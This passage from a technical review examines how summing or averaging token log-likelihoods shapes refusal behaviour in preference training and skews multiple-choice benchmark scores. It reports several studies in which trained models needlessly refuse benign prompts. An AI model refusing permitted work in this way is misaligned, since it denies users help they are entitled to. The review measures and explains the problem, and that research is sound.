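The pair's total weight hardly changes (20.5 against 20), but the refusal's share rises from 2 per cent to half.

The label sets the direction: towards refusing if the refusal is the chosen reply, and away from it if the answer is. Averaging multiplies the refusal's part by 20 in both cases, so it strengthens whatever the label teaches about refusing. Suppose 300 pairs favour a stock refusal and 100 pairs reject it. The net push on each refusal token is then 200 × 0.05 = 10 under the sum and 200 under the mean, both towards refusing. With the counts reversed, both would point away from it. (A model can partly tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so in practice the pushes do not simply cancel.)

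Averaging also has a more direct effect on whether a model refuses, which its first few words usually determine. If the refusal opens with "I" and the answer with "Here", summing pushes the probabilities of these two tokens apart with a combined weight of 0.10, compared with 1.025 for averaging. Most of the weight in the sum falls on the body of the long answer.

A summed loss can fall substantially with little change in the refusal's probability. If the reference model gives the refusal's tokens an average log-probability of −0.50, the refusal's summed log-ratio can rise by at most 5. That alone would reduce the loss only from 0.69 to 0.47, so most of the improvement must come from making the harmful answer less probable. If the loss used the mean log-ratio instead, making the refusal certain would bring the loss almost to zero.

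*From Threat to Tool* (2025) argues that SimPO's length normalization suits safety training because chosen refusals are short and rejected answers are long. This is a rationale rather than a test, and it does not cover pairs in which the refusal is the worse reply.

### A length correction that favoured refusals

Pairs in which the rejected reply is a short refusal are also vulnerable to attempts to remove length bias. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model, starting from Google's Gemma 2 9B, on 74,508 preference pairs from the public Skywork-Reward-Preference collection. They had first removed 2,504 pairs in which truncation had made the two replies identical.

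They tested the model on RM-Bench, a set of 1,327 prompts with correct and incorrect replies. Each reply comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The more elaborate style belongs to the correct reply in the easy split and to the incorrect reply in the hard split. The model scored 87.6 per cent on the easy split and 42.4 per cent on the hard one, as would be expected of a reward model that relies on length.

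To correct the bias, Wang and colleagues gave every training pair a new weight. They estimated how much each pair affected the model's loss on the easy, normal and hard splits, then used these estimates to calculate weights that should make the model worse on the easy split and better on the hard one. About 5 per cent of the weights were negative, and they swapped the chosen and rejected labels for those pairs. They then trained new models on the reweighted data, using five random seeds.

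| RM-Bench accuracy | Easy, before | Easy, after | Normal, before | Normal, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 87.6% | 73.6% | 70.6% | 69.1% | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Harmful prompts, refusal correct | 99.1% | 92.8% | 98.6% | 99.4% | 96.9% | 99.8% |
| Benign prompts, answer correct | 96.3% | 52.2% | 92.2% | 75.4% | 74.9% | 89.1% |

Accuracy on the hard split rose by 14.2 points, and the average over the three splits fell by only 0.4. The average doesn't show how far accuracy fell on benign prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. When the correct reply was a long answer and the incorrect one a short refusal, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent, little better than chance. In a single run, a milder set of weights had a similar but smaller effect, raising accuracy on the hard split by 10.8 points and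 cutting accuracy on these benign comparisons by 24.9.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues searched the training replies for stock refusal phrases and sorted the pairs by which side refused.

| Which reply refuses | Pairs | Average new weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68,510 | 0.99 |
| Only the chosen reply | 2,384 | 0.96 |
| Only the rejected reply | 3,466 | 0.51 |
| Both | 148 | 0.88 |

The correction roughly halved the influence of pairs in which only the rejected reply refused. Within this group, the effect depended on the lengths of the replies. In 2,112 pairs, the chosen reply had more than twice as many words as the refusal. Their average weight was 0.27, compared with 1.07 for pairs whose chosen reply was no longer than the refusal. More than a quarter of the 2,112, nearly 600 pairs, had negative weights and so trained the model to prefer the refusal.

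Length explains about 60 per cent of the reduction in weight for the 2,112 pairs. Other pairs whose chosen reply was more than twice as long as the rejected one had an average weight of 0.56, so the correction also lowered the weight of pairs with rejected refusals for some other reason. Almost all of the 2,112 pairs came from harmless prompts with alarming wording in WildGuard, a safety dataset. These are the training examples that most resemble the benign prompts in RM-Bench.

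Wang and colleagues then repeated the training with the weights of these 2,112 pairs restored to 1. Accuracy on the benign comparisons recovered to 83.0 per cent, which reduced the loss from 44.1 points to 13.3. The gain on the hard split was 14.6 points, compared with 14.2 before. Because nothing else about the training changed, this is good evidence that these pairs, less than 3 per cent of the data, caused most of the loss. The remaining 13.3 points must have other causes.

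Two further experiments varied the correction. The first based the weights only on the difference in word counts, which did much more harm. In a single run, accuracy on the easy split fell to 46.3 per cent. These weights were deliberately strong, and a milder version might do better. The second set a separate target for each of RM-Bench's five categories, which worked well for refusals. Accuracy on the benign comparisons fell only from 96.3 to 94.6 per cent, while the hard split gained 10.2 points. But this version lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, another test of reward models, compared with 1.4 for the original correction.

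The reward model outputs its score directly, and no step in the study sums or averages a reply's likelihood, so the result concerns length correction rather than likelihood averaging. Averaging would have the opposite effect on the 2,112 pairs, because it keeps their labels and gives more weight to each token of the rejected refusal.

R-DPO's length penalty is the closer parallel in preference training, since it also weakens the training signal when a long answer is preferred to a short refusal. Wang and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their corrected reward model, so it is unknown how large the effect on a chatbot's refusals would be.

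### Refusal rates that fall after training on refusals

Labelling a refusal as the preferred reply does not guarantee that the model will refuse more, because DPO's loss can fall even when both replies become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall in the preferred reply's likelihood "likelihood displacement".

The simplest experiments used a single prompt and one-token replies. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" became much more probable. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so the model represents them similarly. Training moves the model towards "No" and away from "Never", which largely cancels what the words have in common. The remaining direction can favour unrelated or opposite words.

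The same thing can happen with whole refusals. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe prompts and had each write two replies to every prompt in SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. For more than 70 per cent of prompts, both replies were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

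| Refusal rate on the training prompts | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The data contained no pairs with an answer preferred over a refusal, yet Llama went from refusing three quarters of unsafe prompts to refusing a third. Refusal rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals.

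To identify the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents the text at each position. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the embeddings over the chosen reply and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected reply. The measure is

$$H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2,$$

and a higher value predicts more displacement. On UltraFeedback, it correctly ranked groups of pairs by how far the chosen replies fell. Counting the edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not.

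This measure depends on length, because embeddings from different replies tend to point in broadly similar directions. In the extreme case where every embedding is the same vector of length 1, the measure equals $n_w n_l - n_w^2$. A 10-token refusal chosen over a 400-token answer would score 3,900, and the same pair with the labels reversed would score −156,000. To avoid selecting pairs by length, the researchers used a normalized version for refusals:

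$$\frac{H_w \cdot H_l}{n_w n_l} - \frac{\lVert H_w \rVert^2}{n_w^2}.$$

This score compares the average embeddings of the two replies, and in the extreme case it is zero for both labels. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. When the researchers kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15 per cent also raised refusal rates, but keeping more lowered them again. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen reply also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

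The normalization here applies only to the data-selection measure. Training still used DPO's summed loss, and averaging that loss would not obviously help. If a developer averaged the loss on a mixed dataset and multiplied *β* by 200, a pair of 10-token refusals would have 20 times the weight it has under the summed loss, which could make displacement worse. The refusal experiments do not test this prediction.

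Mixing the two kinds of pair could make the problem worse. In an analysis of one-token replies, Razin and colleagues show that training lowers the probability of a chosen reply further if the same reply is rejected for other prompts, particularly prompts that the model represents similarly. This applies to a stock refusal that is chosen for harmful requests and rejected for harmless requests with alarming wording.

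Later work supports parts of this account. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a single pair works as intended, but also raises the probability of replies similar in meaning to the chosen one. The paper suggests that such effects between examples may cause displacement in larger datasets. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed in experiments that when the combined probability of the chosen and rejected replies falls, replies outside the data become more likely.

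Chosen replies can also keep losing probability as training continues. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences about summaries. Under DPO, 99.99 per cent of the chosen replies that had become less probable after the first pass through the data fell further in the second, compared with 10.91 per cent under a modified loss.

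The cause is less certain than the effect. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups attribute the effect to pairs of similar replies but measure similarity differently, and it says only that such pairs "might contribute more than others". Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO always reduces refusals, and their refusal experiments used two small, now old models.

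### Experiments that count both kinds of error

The refusal rate on harmful prompts alone doesn't show whether a model has better judgement or refuses indiscriminately. *DOG-DPO* (2026) therefore also tests its models on 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a test for over-refusal, and counts a partial refusal as half. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports refusal rates on both benign and harmful prompts for each stage of training.

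In experiments, DPO has both lowered and raised over-refusal. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model trained on example replies in Hausa refused 40.5 per cent of benign prompts. DPO on pairs that ranked refusal above compliance reduced this to 11.0 per cent, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO made a model safer but raised needless refusals on XSTest from 8 to 19 per cent. With a more standard way of selecting the pairs, the rate reached 48 per cent.

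The starting points probably account for some of the difference, since the Hausa model already refused far too much and the other model did not. The Hausa result is still surprising because the pairs favoured refusals. The paper's explanation is that DPO widens the gap between refusing and complying, but that alone would not make a model answer benign prompts more often. Displacement could also explain the result, although the model still refused every harmful prompt, which counts against a general loss of refusals.

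Neither experiment compares the sum with the mean. Readers may not be able to tell which one a study used from the name of its method. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) says that developers commonly apply length normalization to DPO-like methods without stating it.

Comparisons between named methods change too much at once to isolate the effect of averaging. *MPO* (2025) compares its own method for multilingual safety training with several others, including IPO, ORPO, R-DPO and SimPO. But SimPO, as Meng and colleagues define it, differs from DPO by removing the reference model and adding a margin, as well as by averaging likelihoods.

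*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO, ORPO, SimPO and training on example replies, using questions that an image cannot answer. Training increased refusals substantially, but some replies used refusal phrases and still attempted an answer, so counting those phrases would misclassify them. The paper also checks for refusals of harmless requests to describe an image, but it does not measure harmful compliance or claim that the comparison isolates a mechanism.

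None of these experiments isolates the choice between summing and averaging. To isolate it, a developer would train the same starting model on the same pairs with DPO and with length-normalized DPO, changing only the division by length and the *β* that goes with it. The developer would run each version with several values of *β* and several random seeds, then measure needless refusals on harmless prompts and compliance with harmful ones. Averaging would be better only if it made fewer errors of one kind when both versions made the other kind at the same rate. A 10 per cent refusal rate measured on 250 prompts has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so detecting small differences would require a larger test set.

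The experiment should use three sets of pairs: harmful requests with a short refusal chosen, harmless requests with a short refusal rejected, and a mixture of the two. If the weights in the worked example are a good guide, averaging should increase refusals with the first set and reduce them with the second. A control would replace the short refusals with ones that give reasons and are as long as the answers. Summing and averaging would then weight the tokens almost equally, so any difference due to length should disappear. Recording the log-likelihood of the chosen refusals would show whether displacement had occurred.

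### Sorting pairs by refusal and length

Averages for a whole dataset can hide the pairs that matter. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) examined HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They found refusals in 72 to 73 per cent of both chosen and rejected replies, and chosen replies averaged only about three words longer. The refusal rate seems high, and they do not explain how they detected refusals, so the exact figure is doubtful.

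Even accurate totals would not rule out large length differences within pairs. If 1,000 pairs each had a 10-token refusal and a 400-token answer, and the refusal were chosen in half of them, chosen and rejected replies would have the same average length and refusal rate, even though one reply in every pair was 40 times as long as the other.

A developer should label each reply as a refusal or not, and sort the pairs by which side refuses. Searching for stock phrases is a quick way to start, but it misses refusals in unusual wording, so the developer should also check a sample by hand. Each group can then be divided by length ratio, for example into pairs where the chosen reply is more than twice as long as the rejected one, less than half as long, or in between. Recording whether each request was harmful also helps.

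| Which reply refuses | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Only the chosen reply | Harmless requests with the wrong label, and very short refusals, whose tokens gain the most weight from averaging |
| Only the rejected reply | Long chosen answers, which a length filter may drop and a length penalty may discount |
| Both | Replies so similar that training may make both less probable |
| Neither | Ordinary length bias |

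The developer should repeat the count after any filtering or reweighting, using the total weight of each group as well as the number of pairs. The most important comparison is between pairs where a long answer was chosen over a short refusal and other pairs with the same length ratio. If the refusal pairs lose a much larger share of their weight, the correction is removing the examples that teach the model when not to refuse.

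## Scoring multiple-choice answers

In preference training, the labels can correct a score that starts out favouring short or long replies. A multiple-choice test takes the highest-scoring option as the model's answer without any such correction, so any length bias in the score directly affects the result.

### From options to an answer

To score a question, a program appends each option to the question separately, runs the model on the combined text and keeps the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. It combines these into a score for each option and picks the option with the highest score. Four options need up to four runs, but Biderman and colleagues point out that a one-token option doesn't need its own run, because every run already gives the probability of each possible first token.

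In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question and a cue such as "Answer:", so the options never appear together. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) note in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for running such tests, that this format cannot deal properly with "none of the above" because the prompt doesn't include the other options.

Four scores are common. In the table, *x* is the question, *y* is an option with *n* tokens and *B* bytes, *S* is the summed log-likelihood, and $x_0$ is a neutral prompt, such as "Answer:" with no question before it.

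| Score | Formula | Name in the Language Model Evaluation Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $S(y \mid x)$ | acc |
| Mean per token | $S(y \mid x)/n$ | – |
| Per byte | $S(y \mid x)/B$ | acc_norm |
| Pointwise mutual information | $S(y \mid x) - S(y \mid x_0)$ | acc_mutual_info |

EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a post from the research group behind the harness, explains that summing likelihoods biases a model towards shorter options when lengths differ a lot. Descriptions of acc_norm conflict. Biderman and colleagues say it normalises by bytes and Gu and colleagues say by characters, while Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Metrics*, report that the harness counts characters in practice. The difference matters only when options mix characters of different byte lengths, such as digits and Chinese characters.

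Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the question raises the log-likelihood of an option. Like DPO's log-ratio, it subtracts a baseline and can be positive, but it gets the baseline by changing the prompt rather than the model.

### A worked question

Suppose a test includes the question "Do antibiotics cure a sore throat?" The qualified answer is correct, because antibiotics act on bacteria and viruses cause most sore throats. The log-likelihoods in this example are invented.

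| Option | Tokens | Bytes | Sum | Mean | Per byte | Sum without the question | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 3 | −1.4 | −1.40 | −0.47 | −2.0 | 0.6 |
| Only if bacteria are causing it | 6 | 31 | −9.0 | −1.50 | −0.29 | −20.0 | 11.0 |
| It cannot be determined | 4 | 23 | −4.4 | −1.10 | −0.19 | −6.0 | 1.6 |

"Yes", the shortest option, scores highest under the sum. "It cannot be determined" scores highest under both the mean and the per-byte score, and the right answer, "Bacteria", scores highest only under PMI. Length normalization helps the stock phrase "It cannot be determined", as it helps a stock caveat, because the later words are easy to predict from the earlier ones. PMI removes most of this advantage because the phrase is almost as likely without the question, whereas "Bacteria" is far more likely after a question about antibiotics.

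However, PMI can work against short answers that are right. The baseline sets a ceiling on each option's PMI, which is 2.0 for "Yes" and 20.0 for "It cannot be determined". Even if the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.9, its PMI would be only 1.9, whereas the long option could have a PMI of 11.0 with a probability of about 1 in 8,000. A short option that declines to answer has a similar handicap when declining is correct.

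*Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that picks the option for which the question and answer together have the lowest perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-likelihood, so the average here includes the question's tokens as well as the option's. If the question has 12 tokens that average −3.0, the means for the whole text are −2.88 with "Yes", −2.53 with "It cannot be determined" and −2.50 with the qualified answer. The qualified answer is correct, but it has the highest mean largely because it is the longest. Its tokens are easier to predict than the question's, so adding more of them raises the average. An equally fluent wrong answer of the same length would raise it just as much.

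### Surface form competition

Wording affects these scores even when length does not. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe how different ways of saying the same thing compete for probability. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but the model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is not an option. In another, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" in a correct answer lowered its log-likelihood from about −16 to −20, making it roughly 55 times less probable. They add that generic answers such as "I don't know" often have high probability, which matters for any test that offers one as an option.

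Their remedy is a version of PMI with a baseline prompt chosen for the task, such as "because" for questions about causes. They found likelihoods with no context too erratic. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on five of their tests. The first four contain science or common-sense questions, and the fifth, HellaSwag, involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage.

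| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Sum | Mean | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

PMI was best or tied for best on 62.5 to 87 per cent of the 16 test sets, depending on the model. An older model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, and many are odd even without the context. PMI may do worse there because it subtracts that oddness, which is a useful clue. It may do worse on ARC-Easy because many of the right answers are stock phrases, which summed likelihood favours.

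Holtzman and colleagues also suggest why dividing by length often helps. If tokens are about equally common, the number of tokens in an option roughly indicates how unlikely the option is without the question, so averaging partly imitates PMI. The approximation fails for stock phrases. In the worked question, the tokens of "It cannot be determined" average −1.5 without the question, compared with −3.3 for the qualified answer, but averaging does not adjust for this difference.

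The evidence that competition causes PMI's advantage is weaker than the evidence for the advantage itself. Holtzman and colleagues reversed a test about causes and effects so that the options moved into the prompt and the model always scored the same sentence. With only one sentence to score, the sum, the mean and PMI must pick the same option. If competition had been lowering the sum's accuracy, that accuracy should have risen in the reversed test. It rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the two largest. The reversed sentences may be less natural, which could hide a gain. In a later reply, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues found that moving probability from unlisted wordings to the listed options does not reliably improve accuracy.

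### Effects on accuracy and ranking

Pimentel and colleagues tested four models using the sum, the mean and the per-character score. These are the results for Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, MedQA (medical exam questions) and MMLU (questions on 57 subjects).

| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | MedQA | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 61.2% | 42.9% | 58.2% | 54.0% |
| Mean per token | 80.0% | 39.8% | 54.1% | 56.2% |
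| Per character | 81.0% | 38.3% | 52.5% | 57.0% |

Normalization raised accuracy by about 20 points on HellaSwag and lowered it by 4 to 6 points on MMLU and MedQA when the divisor was the number of characters. Yet the four models ranked in the same order under all three scores on every test. The models differed a lot in ability, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking of closely matched models would also stay the same.

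Pimentel and colleagues tested whether length caused the errors by comparing the length of each right option with the median length of the wrong ones. Right and wrong options had similar lengths overall. With summed likelihoods, Mistral-7B's wrong choices on HellaSwag tended to be too short, and normalization reduced this bias. On MedQA, normalization introduced a bias.

One possible reason is that Pimentel and colleagues describe scoring an option's letter together with its text. If the prompt lists the options, the letter largely settles the choice, because the remaining tokens are copied from the prompt. Suppose the letter B scores −0.7 and is followed by three copied tokens at −0.02 each, while D scores −1.4 and is followed by 15 such tokens. The sums are −0.76 for B and −1.70 for D, so B wins. The means are −0.19 and −0.11, so D wins because it has more text to copy, even though the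 model gave B's letter twice the probability.

Gu and colleagues compared four scores (sum, per token, per character and PMI) on 15 models without instruction training, using the cloze format. The table shows how many models had their highest accuracy with each of the two most successful scores.

| Test | Per character best | PMI best | Score that OLMES prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 15 | 0 | Per character |
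| ARC-Easy | 13 | 0 | Per character |
| MMLU | 7 | 8 | Per character |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 8 | PMI |
| ARC-Challenge | 5 | 10 | PMI |
| OpenBookQA | 0 | 15 | PMI |

They preferred the per-character score for MMLU because PMI needs extra runs of the model. On each of their ten tests, using one prescribed score for all models lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points compared with choosing the best score for each model separately. A fixed rule also prevents developers from picking whichever score makes their model look best. But high accuracy does not prove that a score is free of length bias, because the bias may happen to favour the right answers.

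On BoolQ, where the only options are "yes" and "no", the per-character score did slightly better than the sum for some models. Gu and colleagues call this an accident of spelling. If "yes" has a probability of 0.41 and "no" 0.50, their log-likelihoods are about −0.9 and −0.7. Dividing by three and two letters gives −0.30 and −0.35, so the less probable answer gets the higher score. OLMES uses the sum for BoolQ. Gu and colleagues also reject the usual argument for dividing by bytes or characters instead of tokens, which is that byte and character counts do not depend on the tokenizer. The score only has to rank one question's options under one model, so the tokenizer stays the same.

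Work on other languages has not produced a single best score either. Hugging Face's 2024 project *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages*, also known as FineTasks, implemented 185 tasks in nine languages and trained 49 small models to see which tasks gave dependable results. A good score had to rise steadily during training, vary little between random seeds, stay above chance and rank models consistently. No score was best on all tasks, and sometimes one rose more steadily while another was less noisy.

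*DCAD-2000* (2025), a multilingual dataset paper, recommends taking the higher of the per-character and per-token accuracies on these tasks. This makes length normalization robust to tokenizers that handle a language poorly, but slightly inflates accuracy. If two models get their higher accuracies from different normalizations, part of the difference between them may come from length.

Recent papers still score answers differently. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) follows OLMES in normalising by character count for some tests and by PMI for others. *Global PIQA* (2025), a common-sense test in more than 100 languages, normalises by byte count for models without instruction training. For most uses, it recommends having the model write its answer instead, which avoids likelihoods.

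Test settings, of which normalization is only one, can reverse a ranking of models. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared six models that differed only in their Norwegian training data. One setup scored full answers by their summed likelihoods and reported accuracy. The other scored answer letters, divided their likelihoods by character count, and reported the probability of the right answer. The setups also differed in how they rescaled and combined the results. They ordered 12 of the 15 pairs of models differently (a rank correlation of −0.6), and the training data that ranked first under one setup ranked last under the other.

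Dividing by characters cannot explain that reversal, because all the letters have the same length. Scoring letters instead of full answers might explain it, and so might the other changes. Whatever the cause, a developer who uses such a test to choose training data could make the opposite decision depending on the setup.

### Options that decline or hedge

TruthfulQA and BBQ need separate treatment because declining to answer, or qualifying an answer, is often right in these tests. TruthfulQA, introduced in 2021, asks about common misconceptions. According to *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, TruthfulQA's developers first intended it for open-ended replies and wrote many of the reference answers as paraphrases of one another. The original multiple-choice version has two measures, both based on summed log-likelihoods. MC1 is how often the single best answer scores above every false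 one. MC2 is the true answers' total share of the probability after the sums are converted into probabilities.

Some of the true answers are refusals, such as "I have no comment", while others are long because they carefully correct a misconception. Suppose a question has these three options, again with invented figures.

| Option | Tokens | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt false answer | 6 | −12 | −2.00 |
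| Qualified true answer | 20 | −24 | −1.20 |
| "I have no comment" | 4 | −9 | −2.25 |

If the qualified answer is the designated best one, the model fails the question under MC1. Under MC2 it scores 0.95, almost entirely because of "I have no comment". Without that option, the score would fall to about 0.000006. If the means replaced the sums, the score would be 0.75 with the option and 0.69 without it. A high MC2 score could therefore reflect one short stock phrase rather than a tendency to give careful answers.

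TruthfulQA's developers now recommend a new version with one true and one false answer per question, because future models could exploit a weakness in the old one. The new version removes the effect of having several paraphrases, but a qualified true answer can still be longer than a blunt false one.

BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. Each question offers two people or groups as options, plus an "unknown" option with varied wording, such as "Not enough information" or "Can't be determined". The "unknown" option is right only when the text leaves the question open. BBQ's creators tested models designed or trained to answer questions, so the benchmark has no standard rule for combining the token likelihoods of an ordinary language model. Anyone who scores it from likelihoods must choose a rule, so two groups may report "BBQ accuracy" using different ones. Biderman and colleagues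 mention BBQ as an example of a test that takes many hours to implement well.

Under the sum, changing "Unknown" to "Not enough information" could change the model's answer even if the model treats the two phrases as synonyms. Length normalization could favour whichever phrase is more of a cliché. Overall accuracy may hide either bias. If changing the scoring method raises accuracy from 80 to 95 per cent on open questions and lowers it from 80 to 65 per cent on settled ones, the average over equal numbers of both stays at 80, although the model now chooses "unknown" much more often. A report on BBQ should therefore give the two accuracies separately. These calculations show how option length could affect both benchmarks, but the size of the effect for a particular model has to be measured.

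### Scoring only the letter

Developers can remove length differences by listing the options in the prompt under the labels A, B, C and D and scoring only the labels. Each label is one token, so the sum and the mean are identical, and the per-byte score gives the same ranking. The wording of "It cannot be determined" then gives it no advantage over "Yes", and "none of the above" becomes a usable option because the prompt includes the other options.

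The method works only for models that have learned the format. Biderman and colleagues compared it with the cloze format on ARC-Challenge, where guessing gives about 25 per cent accuracy.

| ARC-Challenge | Full answers, cloze format | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Models can be scored on answer letters or on full answers, which is called the cloze format. Mistral-7B leads Falcon-7B by 10 points in one format and by more than 46 in the other. Gu and colleagues found that one 7-billion-parameter model scored near chance on MMLU with letters until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze scores showed earlier that it was learning. They also found that strong models did much worse in the cloze format. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 69.0 per cent on ARC-Challenge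 with full answers and 93.7 per cent with letters. OLMES therefore tests models in both formats and keeps the better result.

Scoring letters can introduce a different bias, because weaker models sometimes assign too much probability to one label, such as B. If the right answers are spread evenly over the labels, such a model scores close to chance, so the bias lowers its accuracy rather than raising it. Listing the options without labels and scoring their full text, which Qian and colleagues call the hybrid format, brings back length differences.

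### Letters and refusals

Comparing the probabilities of four letters also cannot record a refusal. Even if the model would almost certainly begin its reply with "I can't", the program compares only A, B, C and D and records the most probable letter. This matters for WMDP, a set of 3,668 questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format also changes how the model itself would reply.

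They gave the questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, first with lettered options and then as open questions, reworded where necessary. They sampled ten open replies per question from Llama and eight from Qwen, and searched them for refusal phrases. About 10 per cent of Llama's open replies were refusals, and just over 1 per cent of Qwen's. In the lettered format, they looked at the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, which could have been a refusal, but almost never was. In that format, Llama was about as accurate on questions it usually refused in open form as on those it never refused.

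The main cause was the instruction to reply with a letter. Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama had refused in most open runs but answered correctly with letters, and varied the prompt. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I", which is a good sign of refusal in open replies, where it began 99.5 per cent of Llama's refusals and 1.7 per cent of its other replies. With only the question and the lettered options, this probability was about 0.5. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction to respond with only a letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Results were similar for three wordings of the instruction, wherever it appeared in the prompt.

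The simplest explanation is that the model followed the instruction, since "I" is not one of the permitted letters. Epifantsev and colleagues argue more specifically that selecting a letter competes with producing a refusal inside the model. When they disabled the ten components of Llama that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the refusal sign rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random components in the same layers had little effect. This supports some competition, but 0.05 is far below the 0.5 without the letter instruction, so these components account for only a small part of the change. In Qwen, disabling the corresponding components did not bring refusals back.

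Whatever the mechanism, a WMDP score measures how much hazardous knowledge a model has, but is weak evidence of whether the model would share that knowledge in response to an open question. Epifantsev and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gringras in which switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed safety scores by 5 to 20 points, on tests that included TruthfulQA and BBQ.

### Checking a test for length bias

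A developer can compute the sum, the mean and the per-byte score from the same runs of the model, so reporting all three takes almost no extra compute. PMI needs one more run per option, with the question removed. Those extra runs also show how often the model would pick the right answer without the question. If the result is well above chance, the options themselves contain clues to the answer. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.5 per cent on HellaSwag without the question, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

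The next step is to rank the options in each question from shortest to longest and report accuracy separately by the rank of the right one. If accuracy under the sum is 80 per cent when the right option is shortest and 40 per cent when it is longest, length bias is a likely cause, but the questions may also differ in difficulty. Rescoring the same questions with the mean helps to separate the two. If accuracy is then 65 and 60 per cent, difficulty cannot explain why the gap narrowed.

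Wrong answers can also be used to check for length bias. Suppose the right option is the second longest of four, so two wrong options are shorter and one is longer. If length had no influence and the wrong options were equally plausible, two thirds of the errors would be choices of a shorter option. A much higher share suggests a bias towards short text, and a much lower share suggests a bias towards long text.

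The developer should separately count how often the model chooses an option that declines to answer, both when declining is right and when it is wrong. In a group of 250 questions, an accuracy of 70 per cent has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so small differences between length ranks may be noise. If the model can use the letter format, the developer should also run that and examine the questions where the letter and the full text give different answers.

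## Using likelihood to score a whole reply

Multiple-choice tests compare a few prewritten options, but developers can also use likelihoods to score free-form replies, either to grade their quality or to estimate how likely a model is to refuse. Grading quality means comparing replies of very different lengths, and estimating refusal often means comparing stock phrases of different lengths, so developers again have to choose between the sum and the mean.

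### Grading a reply by its own likelihood

BARTScore (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) grades a text by how probable it is under BART, a model that generates one text from another. The published formula is a weighted sum of token log-probabilities with equal weights, which gives the sum if each weight is 1 and the mean if each is 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens. The released code divides by the number of tokens, so in practice the score is a mean. GPTScore (Fu, Ng, Jiang and Liu, 2023) uses the same kind of formula with larger models and adds an instruction to the prompt that names the quality being scored, such as fluency or informativeness.

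Both methods have the same length effects as plain likelihood. In the earlier invented example, the short refusal had the highest sum and the answer with a stock caveat had the highest mean. GPTScore's instruction might help, since a refusal is an unlikely response to a request for an informative answer. If the instruction lowered the refusal's mean from −0.50 to −1.00 and left the other replies unchanged, the refusal's mean would fall below the direct answer's −0.80. But its sum would be −7, still far above the direct answer's −32.

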